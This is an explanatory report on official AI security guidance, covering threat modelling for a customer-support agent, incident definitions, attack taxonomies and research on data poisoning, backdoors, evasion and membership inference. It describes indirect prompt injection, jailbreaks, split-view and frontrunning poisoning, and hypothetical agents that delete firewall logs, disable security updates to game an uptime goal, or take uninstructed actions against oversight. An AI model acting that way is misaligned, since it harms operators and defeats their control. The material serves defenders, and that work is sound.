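# Security threats, failure modes and incident management for deployed AI systems: what official guidance asks and what incident data show

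## What AI security guidance covers and who issues it

AI security is the branch of cyber security that protects AI systems from people who would steal, corrupt, disable or misdirect them, and limits the damage when someone succeeds. Since late 2023, national cyber agencies and standards bodies have issued a series of documents on how to do this. They write mainly for developers, which build or adapt models or AI systems, and system operators, which deploy and run them, whether or not they built them. Many organisations are both, such as a bank that trains a fraud detector and uses it on its own payments.

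The guidance covers both predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The newest documents are about agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools with limited human intervention.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and people that make it usable. One scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies in 2026, includes most of these parts. In it, an agent sorts customer-support tickets and calls on other company systems to look up account information.

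Such an agent uses a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it, called its training data. Anyone who can alter the training data can alter how the model behaves. While the system runs, the model receives prompts, first a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions and then the customer's message. The surrounding software may also search a document store or the web and add what it finds. The model receives these retrieved documents in the same stream of text as its instructions, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document, which is called indirect prompt injection.

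Tools are the programs the model uses to act, for example to open an account record or send an email. To use them, the agent needs credentials, which are the keys and tokens that prove its identity to other systems. Logs record the prompts, answers and tool calls, and investigators depend on them after an incident.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in November 2023. The guidelines list prompts, user feedback, documentation, logs and test results as assets to protect, alongside models and data. The two agencies single out logs as sensitive data. A log of customer conversations can contain as much private information as the customer database, and an organisation that guards only the model may leave the log exposed.

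### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security practitioners aim to protect three properties of a system and its data. Confidentiality means only authorised people can obtain information. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the system or its data, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability can each fail in ways specific to AI. NCSC and CISA warn that an attacker who can only send queries to a model may be able to reconstruct some of its training data, which breaches confidentiality. Data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data so that the model later behaves as they want, damages integrity. ASD's ACSC describes a "sponge" attack, which harms availability by sending an agent inputs that make it consume so much computing power, memory or tool use that it has no capacity left for anyone else.

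The standard catalogue of attacks on AI follows the same scheme with slightly different words. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, it places indirect prompt injection under all three, because a planted instruction can make a system stall, give false answers or leak data. A useful incident record therefore states both the technique and the harm, since the harm can't be inferred from the technique's name alone.

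They also have a category for misuse, which fits none of the three properties. This category includes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions and produce harmful output, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. During a jailbreak, the system may leak nothing and keep running.

### Threats, vulnerabilities, failure modes and incidents

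Four further terms recur in all the guidance, and writers often confuse them. A threat is a person or event that could cause harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit or an event could trigger. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, with or without an attacker. An incident is an event in which harm has happened or is about to happen.

Another scenario from ASD's ACSC shows how these terms differ. An organisation lets an agent write to any file on company devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider is the threat. The vulnerability is the agent's overly broad access, which works even for requests from outside the privileged IT group. The failure mode is that the agent carries out a destructive instruction unrelated to its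 task, and the incident is the loss of the logs. The distinction matters in practice because narrower file access would have prevented this incident even with the same malicious insider and the same compliant agent.

US agencies share a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident: an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. CISA set out the definition in January 2025 in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to sharing information about such incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) adopted it for a NIST workshop in May 2026.

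The word "imminently" means this definition includes attacks that defenders stopped just in time. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes security tests that the owner approved. The definition also covers systems that an AI system creates, such as software that a coding agent wrote.

The playbook does not cover AI safety or fairness. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or a hiring model that marks down one group of applicants, may do serious harm but does not meet the definition unless someone has compromised it. NCSC and CISA also exclude safety and fairness testing from their guidelines, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, when no adversary is involved.

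### Three kinds of event that counts often merge

"AI incident" can mean an attack on an AI system, an attack people carry out using AI, or a harmful action an AI system takes without being attacked. Each kind needs different responders and different evidence, and readers can learn little about any one kind from a total that combines them.

Attacks that target an AI system include data poisoning, model theft, prompt injection and break-ins at the cloud service on which the model runs.

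In an attack with AI, people use a model as a tool against somebody else. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers used the company's Claude model to help them break into other organisations. The victim of such an attack may not run any AI at all. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) writes that if only the attacker uses AI, it is unclear what new advice the victim's responders need from NIST's general incident-response guidance, Special Publication 800-61. A draft NIST profile of December 2025 has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and thwarting attacks that rely on AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

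An AI system can take harmful actions without being attacked, for example through specification gaming, in which it meets the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. ASD's ACSC gives the hypothetical case of an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots.

Raunak and Cihon use two categories, "AI under attack" and "misuse or malfunction". The second covers both a criminal's use of a model and a model's own error. This grouping suits an agency concerned with the resulting harm, but it is too coarse for a developer or system operator, who needs to find and block a person in cases of misuse but change the system after a malfunction.

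In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling what they call "SI control incidents" during the training and evaluation of agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order directs US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. It does not denote a more powerful class of system. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, written by lawyers, the term covers significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or on human oversight of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent wires money abroad because of a hidden instruction in an email, the agencies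 treat the act as instructed, so the case counts as an attack on an AI system.

Some events still fit both categories. If an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to, its operator has a control incident and the other company has an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Jailbreaks are also hard to classify, because the user attacks the model's safeguards to misuse the model. Anyone who compiles or reads incident figures needs to know which rule the compiler applied to such cases.

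### The main documents

Five documents contain much of the official advice. Besides the three already introduced, they are the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which is European Standard EN 304 223 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

| Document | Issuer | Date | Main audience | Legal force |
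|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | NCSC and CISA, with agencies from 16 other countries | November 2023 | Providers of AI systems, including those that build on other companies' models | None; recommendations |
| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | 31 January 2025 | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Voluntary |
| Adversarial Machine Learning (NIST AI 100-2e2025) | Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | March 2025 | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Voluntary; sets no legal standard |
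| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Adopted 8 December 2025 | Organisations in the AI supply chain | European Standard; binding only where a law or contract requires it |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | ASD's ACSC, with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber security centres | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry bodies that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | None; advice |

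Three of the five developed directly from one another. NCSC and CISA arranged their advice by phase of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The UK government added a phase for the end of a system's life and turned the advice into a Code of 13 principles with numbered provisions. It always intended the Code to feed into a global standard at ETSI, and the resulting standard has the same 13 principles in the same five phases. In a public consultation before the Code was published, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show support among interested parties but are weak evidence of how many organisations follow the Code.

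The main change from the NCSC and CISA guidance to the Code was in who is responsible for what. The guidance places most of the burden on the "provider", because users of an AI component rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge its risks. The Code instead names the roles each principle mainly applies to, including data custodians, who control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. A company that sells models but doesn't develop or deploy them probably falls outside the Code. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but because it is voluntary, the requirements bind only organisations that want to claim they follow it.

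ETSI's text has a firmer status because national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. A companion ETSI document explains how to assess whether a system conforms, so buyers and auditors can test systems against the standard.

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but does not prescribe a programme of work. NCSC and CISA pointed readers to an early draft in 2023, and NIST published the first full edition in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025. SC Media reported that the current edition added a section on the security of agents and expanded the treatment of supply-chain attacks. ETSI's December 2025 standard still cites the 2024 edition. The citation is only for information, but a team that relies on the standard's reading list will miss the new material.

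NIST said in 2025 that it planned to update the taxonomy every year. The policy database of the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental economic organisation, still listed the March 2025 edition when an analyst updated the entry in May 2026.

In its agentic guidance, ASD's ACSC includes the 2023 guidelines, the UK Code and the ETSI standard in its list of resources. It cautions that existing threat catalogues concentrate on LLMs and may miss attacks unique to agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

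None of this guidance is law, though it may come to matter in court. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that the agentic guidance will help shape duties of care, the standards courts use to judge whether an organisation was negligent. This is a lawyer's forecast, not a ruling, but it gives even a system operator with no regulatory duty a reason to record which provisions it followed and why it departed from others.

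### Why the agencies place AI security inside cyber security

The agentic guidance from the six agencies asks organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. The agencies reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on software and hardware, operate over networks and exchange data with other services, so they face many of the same threats as an organisation's other IT. For example, a thief can use a stolen access key whether it belongs to an agent or a payroll program. Established practices such as continuous monitoring and least privilege (giving a user, program or agent only the access its task requires) therefore apply to AI from the start.

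The UK government and ETSI likewise define AI security as a subset of cyber security, but both justify a separate document by citing differences between AI and other software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The government describes its AI Code as an addendum to its code of practice for software, and an operator with a sound existing security programme can also treat the AI provisions as additions to that programme.

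The guidance is weakest on incidents that involve no attacker. An AI system can be technically secure and still cause harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision, and NIST addressed this problem in a road map after its May 2026 workshop. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise Special Publication 800-61 and is considering two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Some workshop participants feared that an automated attack or a failing agent could move faster than staff could respond. The October practices fill some of the gap, but the agencies wrote them chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, so a company that has bought an agent will have to adapt them.

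## Writing a threat model for an AI system

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. Teams use it to choose defences and decide what to monitor. ASD's ACSC also tells developers to base their test scenarios on the threat model.

### What the guidance requires

Under the heading "Model the threats to your system", NCSC and CISA ask providers to work out what would happen to the system, its users, organisations and wider society if someone compromised an AI component or it behaved unexpectedly. Providers should assess AI-specific threats and document their decisions. They should also consider that sensitive data makes a system a more attractive target, and that threats may grow as attackers use AI to automate their work. When providers can't mitigate a risk, they should tell users further down the supply chain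 what risk those users are accepting and how to use the component securely.

The UK government developed this into Principle 3 of its Code, and ETSI repeated the provisions almost word for word in clause 5.1.3 of EN 304 223.

| Code | EN 304 223 | Duty | Who owes it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Developers and system operators | Shall |
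| 3.1 | 5.1.3-1 | Review the threat model regularly and cover AI-specific attacks | Developers and system operators | Should |
| 3.1.1 | 5.1.3-1.1 | Repeat the process when a setting is added or changed | Nobody named; the principle applies mainly to developers and system operators | Shall |
| 3.1.2 | 5.1.3-1.2 | Manage risks from model functions the system does not need | Developers | Shall |
| 3.1.3 | 5.1.3-1.3 | Apply controls, taking account of cost and risk tolerance | System operators | Shall |
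| 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | Tell system operators about threats developers cannot resolve | Developers, by implication | Shall |
| 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | Pass this information on to end-users | System operators | Shall |
| 3.3 | 5.1.3-3 | Get assurance that outside parties can handle the risks they are responsible for | System operators | Should |
| 3.4 | 5.1.3-4 | Monitor and review infrastructure continuously | Developers and system operators | Should |

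Organisations must analyse threats ("shall"), but covering AI-specific attacks is only a recommendation ("should"), so a threat model could meet the requirement without mentioning any of those attacks.

The UK government gives three examples of attacks, all of which concern training data: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). Prompt injection is missing from the provision. A system operator that rents an LLM should add it to the list, because the operator has little control over how the supplier trained the model but a lot of control over what text reaches it.

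The documents also differ in scope. NCSC and CISA include unexpected behaviour and harm to society, whereas Principle 3 covers security risks. Unlike Principle 3, the NCSC and CISA section on threat modelling does not require the work to be repeated when a setting changes. ETSI counts a business responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance as a system operator, which could include a maintenance contractor that the Code's definition leaves out. ETSI also notes that system operators can become "providers" under the EU AI Act if they change a system.

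ETSI defines threat modelling as work done during design and development, but its provision requires it at any stage of the system's life. Organisations should follow the provision, because operators often change an agent's tools and permissions after launch.

### Eight steps

The provisions state duties but not a procedure. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, gives example measures for each provision. Combined with the agencies' other advice, these measures suggest eight steps. The example is the customer-support agent described earlier, which can now also issue refunds.

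1. List the assets. Microsoft advises including things a conventional inventory would omit, such as users' trust, the correctness of answers and the integrity of an agent's actions. The support agent's list would also have account records, refund money, credentials and logs.

2. Draw the data flows and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as where a customer's ticket enters the prompt. The diagram should show the system as it really runs, including its memory, its tools and the points where a person approves an action. Sotiropoulos also includes unused functions. If a text chatbot runs on a model that can read images, the team should ask what an attacker could do by sending one. For a fraud detector, he includes the development environment, where someone could tamper with the model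 before launch.

3. Name the attackers, and state what access and knowledge each has. A customer can only send tickets, while a supplier's component may run inside the system. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* explains why knowledge matters: attackers who know which open model a service is built on can develop an attack against that model and then use it on the service. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* suggests asking who can contribute to the training data, and how you would attack your own data sources to harm a competitor.

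4. List the attacks that could cross each boundary. Sotiropoulos suggests a template based on an established method, such as STRIDE, filled in with threats from an AI taxonomy. STRIDE is a checklist of spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Teams should also list failures that need no attacker. Microsoft points out that models perform differently across languages and dialects, so a support agent might misread some customers' tickets more often than others'. NCSC recommends asking what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose and how staff would notice, since they can't rely on the model to detect this itself.

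5. Rate likelihood, impact and reversibility. ASD's ACSC asks organisations to classify an agent's actions by all three, and the same ratings work for threats. They depend on how people use the system. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection high for a recruitment chatbot and low for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating is only safe if outsiders can't get text into those documents.

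6. Choose controls. NCSC suggests adding rules outside the model, which still work when the model is wrong. For permissions, Sotiropoulos recommends listing every system the agent can reach and asking a security specialist what harm it could do with that access. He also advises checking what happens if the agent uses its tools in the wrong order.

7. Record the risks that remain, who accepted them and why. The UK government and ETSI both warn that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even after an organisation applies controls. A developer should pass on what it can't fix. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, it tells the operator that a document summariser may be open to indirect prompt injection, so that the operator can add checks on PDFs.

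8. Decide which events will trigger a review. These should include a new tool, permission, data source or model version. Sotiropoulos adds changes as small as a new feedback option in a chatbot or a different detection threshold in a fraud system, as well as news of an attack technique becoming popular. Between such events, he interprets "regularly" as anything from continuous review for high-risk systems to annual review for low-risk ones.

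### What the recommended taxonomies cover

ASD's ACSC recommends MITRE ATLAS and the work of the OWASP GenAI Security Project as sources for the fourth step. MITRE is a US non-profit research organisation, and OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security.

MITRE organises ATLAS by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, gaining access or stealing data. Under each tactic, ATLAS lists techniques for achieving that aim, and it also includes mitigations and case studies. This structure makes it good for tracing a path from an attacker's first contact to the final harm. According to NCSC, the entries draw on real-world observation, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. Some entries therefore show only what is possible, and a technique's presence in ATLAS is not evidence that criminals use it. A team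 that relies on ATLAS alone will tend to overlook failures that involve no attacker.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (2025) is a list of risk categories:

- prompt injection
- sensitive information disclosure
- supply chain
- data and model poisoning
- improper output handling
- excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs
- system prompt leakage
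- vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the searchable stores from which a model retrieves documents
- misinformation
- unbounded consumption of computing resources

The list is short enough to work through in a meeting, but it mixes causes with effects. If a planted instruction makes the support agent reveal account details, the event is both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, so a team that scores each category separately may count it twice.

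OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications (2026) covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. It focuses more than the other OWASP list on harm that lasts or spreads. For example, an attacker could plant a false refund policy in an agent's memory and benefit from it weeks later. Neither list shows how likely a risk is in a particular system, because that depends on the system's users, permissions and data.

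In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) gave OWASP's LLM list as its example of specific advice for technologies such as LLMs and agents. The May 2026 guidance also includes OWASP's agentic list among its resources. The agencies warn there of gaps in ATLAS and the LLM list, but do not assess whether the agentic list fills them. A sensible approach is to trace attack paths with ATLAS, then check for missing categories with both OWASP lists.

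### System Theoretic Process Analysis

ASD's ACSC argues that analysing an agent's components one at a time is not enough, because security risks often come from interactions between them. It recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its security extension, STPA-Sec.

An STPA analyst starts with the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of which parts of the system give commands to which others and what feedback they receive. Each command can be unsafe in four ways:

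- the controller does not give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it should not
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In the support example, the agent sends an "issue refund" command to a payment service and receives a confirmation. The loss is the company's money, and the hazard is that the company pays out more than it owes. One unsafe control action is issuing a refund that the payment service has already paid.

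This could happen in at least three ways. If the confirmation arrives late, the agent might assume the payment failed and try again. A customer might open two tickets about the same order, and two copies of the agent might handle them at the same time. Or a customer might falsely claim that the first refund never arrived, and the agent might believe it.

Only the last of these involves an attacker, so a team that only went through a list of attacks would probably miss the first two, in which every part may be working as designed. One rule deals with all three: the payment service must never refund more on an order than the customer is owed, whatever the agent requests.

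STPA does not produce likelihoods, so it is better for finding threats than for ranking them. An analyst who draws the control structure wrongly will miss hazards.

### A threat table for the support agent

In the scenario from ASD's ACSC, a company connects its support agent to a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions (stored results of its earlier permission checks), so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The version here has a single agent that also issues refunds.

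All the numbers in the table are invented. Expected annual loss is the number of events a year times the cost of each event times the share of that cost the company can't recover. That share stands in for reversibility.

| Threat | Events a year | Cost per event | Share not recovered | Expected annual loss | Expected annual loss after refund check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer plants instructions in a ticket and gets a refund that is not due | 60 | £400 | 90% | £21,600 | £1,080 |
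| Customer gets the agent to reveal someone else's account | 4 | £4,500 | 100% | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Attacker takes over the scheduling component and uses the agent's access | 0.05 | £300,000 | 80% | £12,000 | £4,800 |
| Attacker sends tickets that use up the agent's capacity | 2 | £2,000 | 100% | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Agent repeats a refund after a late confirmation, with no attacker | 200 | £50 | 30% | £3,000 | £150 |

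Suppose the company now has the payment service check every refund against the order record and refuse any that is not due. Refunds from planted instructions fall from 60 a year to 3, and repeated refunds from 200 to 10. An attacker who takes over the scheduling component can still steal data but can't pay out money, so the cost of that event falls to £120,000.

The total expected loss drops from £58,600 a year to £28,030, so the check is worth having if it costs less than about £30,000 a year. The check also moves planted refund instructions from first place to fourth, which leaves the disclosure of another customer's account as the largest risk. The company should next give the agent a new credential for each ticket that works only on the account of the customer who opened the ticket. This would also limit what an attacker could do through the scheduling component.

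The ranking is sensitive to the least certain estimate, which is how often someone takes over the scheduling component. The table assumes once every 20 years. If it happened once every five years, the expected loss would be £48,000 before the refund check and £19,200 after it, and this threat would rank first in both cases. Teams should therefore record a range for each estimate and check whether the ranking changes within that range. They should also look at the largest single loss, because a small company might survive years of minor refund fraud but not one bill for £300,000.

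### How practitioners model AI threats

Research on this subject began with predictive models. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that academic work had moved away from what attackers do. Researchers often studied attackers who use gradients, calculations from inside a model that show how to alter an input to change the output. The paper's case studies of industry systems suggested that real attackers often succeed with simpler methods, such as altering a company's logo on a phishing page so that a detector fails to recognise it.

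Grosse and colleagues tested the assumptions more widely in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), comparing the threat models behind the six most studied attacks with survey answers from 271 industry practitioners. All six applied to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice. The survey covers how organisations build and expose their systems, so it can't be used to estimate how often those systems are attacked.

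LLM agents have changed which attackers matter, but they also support the case for considering simple attacks. A customer can attack an agent by writing a misleading ticket, without access to the model or any mathematics. A threat model that focuses on sophisticated attacks on the model could miss this customer.

Many teams also lack the knowledge to do the work. NCSC cites research showing that many machine-learning practitioners don't know the vulnerabilities of the algorithms they use or don't have the tools to assess them. Microsoft reports that its customers accept the need to secure AI systems but don't know how. This is a supplier's impression, given without figures, but it fits the research NCSC cites.

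### Signs that a threat model is inadequate

A reviewer can find most weaknesses by comparing the threat model with the running system. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a company checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its outputs, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The original assessment might have been accurate when it was written, but nobody updated it.

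The following signs should prompt a reviewer to send a threat model back:

- The team has copied a Top 10 list but has not drawn the system's data flows.
- The permissions in the diagram don't match the credentials the agent actually holds.
- The authors write only "an attacker" and don't state what access or knowledge that person has.
- Every threat needs an attacker, so the team has not considered events such as a repeated refund.
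- The main control is a sentence in the system prompt, such as an instruction never to pay a refund without a receipt. A planted instruction may override it.
- The ratings have no reasons beside them, so nobody can tell when they have stopped being true.
- The system operator has never asked the developer which threats it could not resolve.
- Nobody has signed for the remaining risks, or the team claims there are none.
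- The last review took place before the latest change of model, tool or permission.

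## Attacks on training data, models and the supply chain

Attackers can tamper with what a model learns, query a finished model to fool it or extract information, or plant malicious code in the packages and files an AI system depends on. The access they need ranges from an ordinary customer account to a stolen publishing key, and victims often don't notice the attack.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) divides known attacks into eleven types by technique. They wrote this guide for the Japan AI Safety Institute partly because NIST's taxonomy lists some attacks more than once. Model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers there. They also found that NIST's taxonomy has no entry for code injection, which includes malicious code hidden in a model file, and that MITRE ATLAS has none for adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards.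 A team that checks only one catalogue can miss these attacks.

### Data poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning works because a model learns from examples regardless of who wrote them. If enough examples pair a certain input with a certain output, the model learns the pairing. Crude poisoning makes a model less accurate or teaches it falsehoods. More selective poisoning creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

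When a developer trains on public web data, an attacker doesn't need to break into anything. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with five partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes two methods:

- Split-view poisoning exploits datasets that are really lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains expire, the attacker buys them, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the attacker's content. Buying enough domains often costs about $1,000, and for one image dataset, COYO-700M, it could cost $60.
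- Frontrunning poisoning exploits sites that publish copies of themselves on a schedule. Wikipedia does this twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make edits just before the copy. Volunteers may soon correct the live page, but the copy keeps the false version. Researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. This is an estimate of what is possible, not a count of attacks.

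Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, gives other people a chance to corrupt the model, including contractors who write the examples and customers whose conversations the company reuses. The NSA asks organisations to protect user feedback to the same standard as the original training data.

The agency also suggests that an abrupt drop in accuracy points to poisoning, while a slow decline points to data drift, the gradual change in inputs that makes any model less accurate over time. This test may work for crude poisoning, but it won't reveal a backdoor, because accuracy doesn't fall until someone uses the trigger.

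### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. At 0.1%, a frequently studied figure, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) would take 260 million tokens of malicious text. Large models therefore seemed harder to poison than small ones, because they are trained on more data.

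Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more clean data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

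The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers counted the attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by 50 after the trigger. The rises exceeded 200.

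The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger.

These results make poisoning look much easier than the percentage figures did, but Souly and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack. They put the poison straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get documents past a developer's collection and filtering. They also had the backdoor produce gibberish, one of the less harmful possible outputs, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and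 they describe earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive.

### Controls on training data

NSA's main recommendations are to record where data came from and check that nobody has changed it. Curators should publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the item changes. Anyone who downloads the data should recompute the hashes and discard items that don't match. Whoever revises the data should digitally sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data.

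Hash checks work well against split-view poisoning, because the content on a purchased domain will no longer match the curator's hash. But they can't detect data that was already malicious when the curator first hashed it, as in frontrunning. To counter frontrunning, the agencies suggest that sites collect pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for review.

Data from a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare against, so the agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many independent sites. They advise organisations that can't check such data not to use it, and they admit that filtering at this scale is still a "best-effort endeavor".

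NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing in far more clean data made almost no difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken a backdoor. In a test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly reduced the attack's success rate. A developer who wants to counteract suspected poisoning should therefore put the trusted data last, and should not assume that a large dataset protects the model.

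### Evasion by adversarial examples

In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input. If f is the model and x is an input it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and r is the largest change that would escape attention. The altered input is an adversarial example.

Small changes to an input can be enough to change a model's decision because the model adds up their effects. Suppose a fraud detector multiplies each of 1,000 features of a payment by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and blocks any payment that scores above zero. A fraudulent payment scores 0.8. If the attacker can move every feature by only 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score, the total falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0, to −0.2, and the payment goes through.

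The example assumes that the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can alter every feature. A fraudster rarely has either advantage. The age of an account and the location of a shop, for instance, are hard to change. An attacker without inside knowledge can still submit variations and see how the model responds, or develop the attack on a similar open model. But Apruzzese and colleagues argued that many real attackers succeed with cruder methods that involve no calculation.

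The input looks normal, and the victim may discover the wrong decision only weeks later, when a customer disputes a charge. Bursts of near-identical queries may come first. NSA mentions adversarial examples only briefly, but some of its general advice applies. It recommends monitoring the deployed system for unusual behaviour, securing its query interface, and combining several different models so that one error doesn't decide the outcome. An operator can also return a yes or no instead of a precise score, which gives an attacker less information.

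### Membership inference

Membership inference can do harm even though it shows only that a record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was used reveals their cancer diagnosis.

The attack works because models usually fit the examples they were trained on a little better than other examples. The attacker, who already has the record, queries the model with it and checks whether the model's confidence is suspiciously high. These queries look like ordinary use to the victim. The strongest attacks compare the result with reference models the attacker has trained with and without the record.

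Researchers often measure success by the attack's advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an advantage of zero. The average can hide serious exposure, as in this invented case with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members:

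| Records | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (9,500 in each group) | 4,750 (50%) | 4,750 (50%) | 0 points |
| Unusual (500 in each group) | 495 (99%) | 5 (1%) | 98 points |
| All (10,000 in each group) | 5,245 (52.45%) | 4,755 (47.55%) | 4.9 points |

An attack with an advantage of only 4.9 points can still be harmful. It does no better than a coin toss on ordinary people, but when it flags someone with an unusual record, perhaps of a rare disease, it is right 99% of the time. Evaluators should therefore measure how many members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

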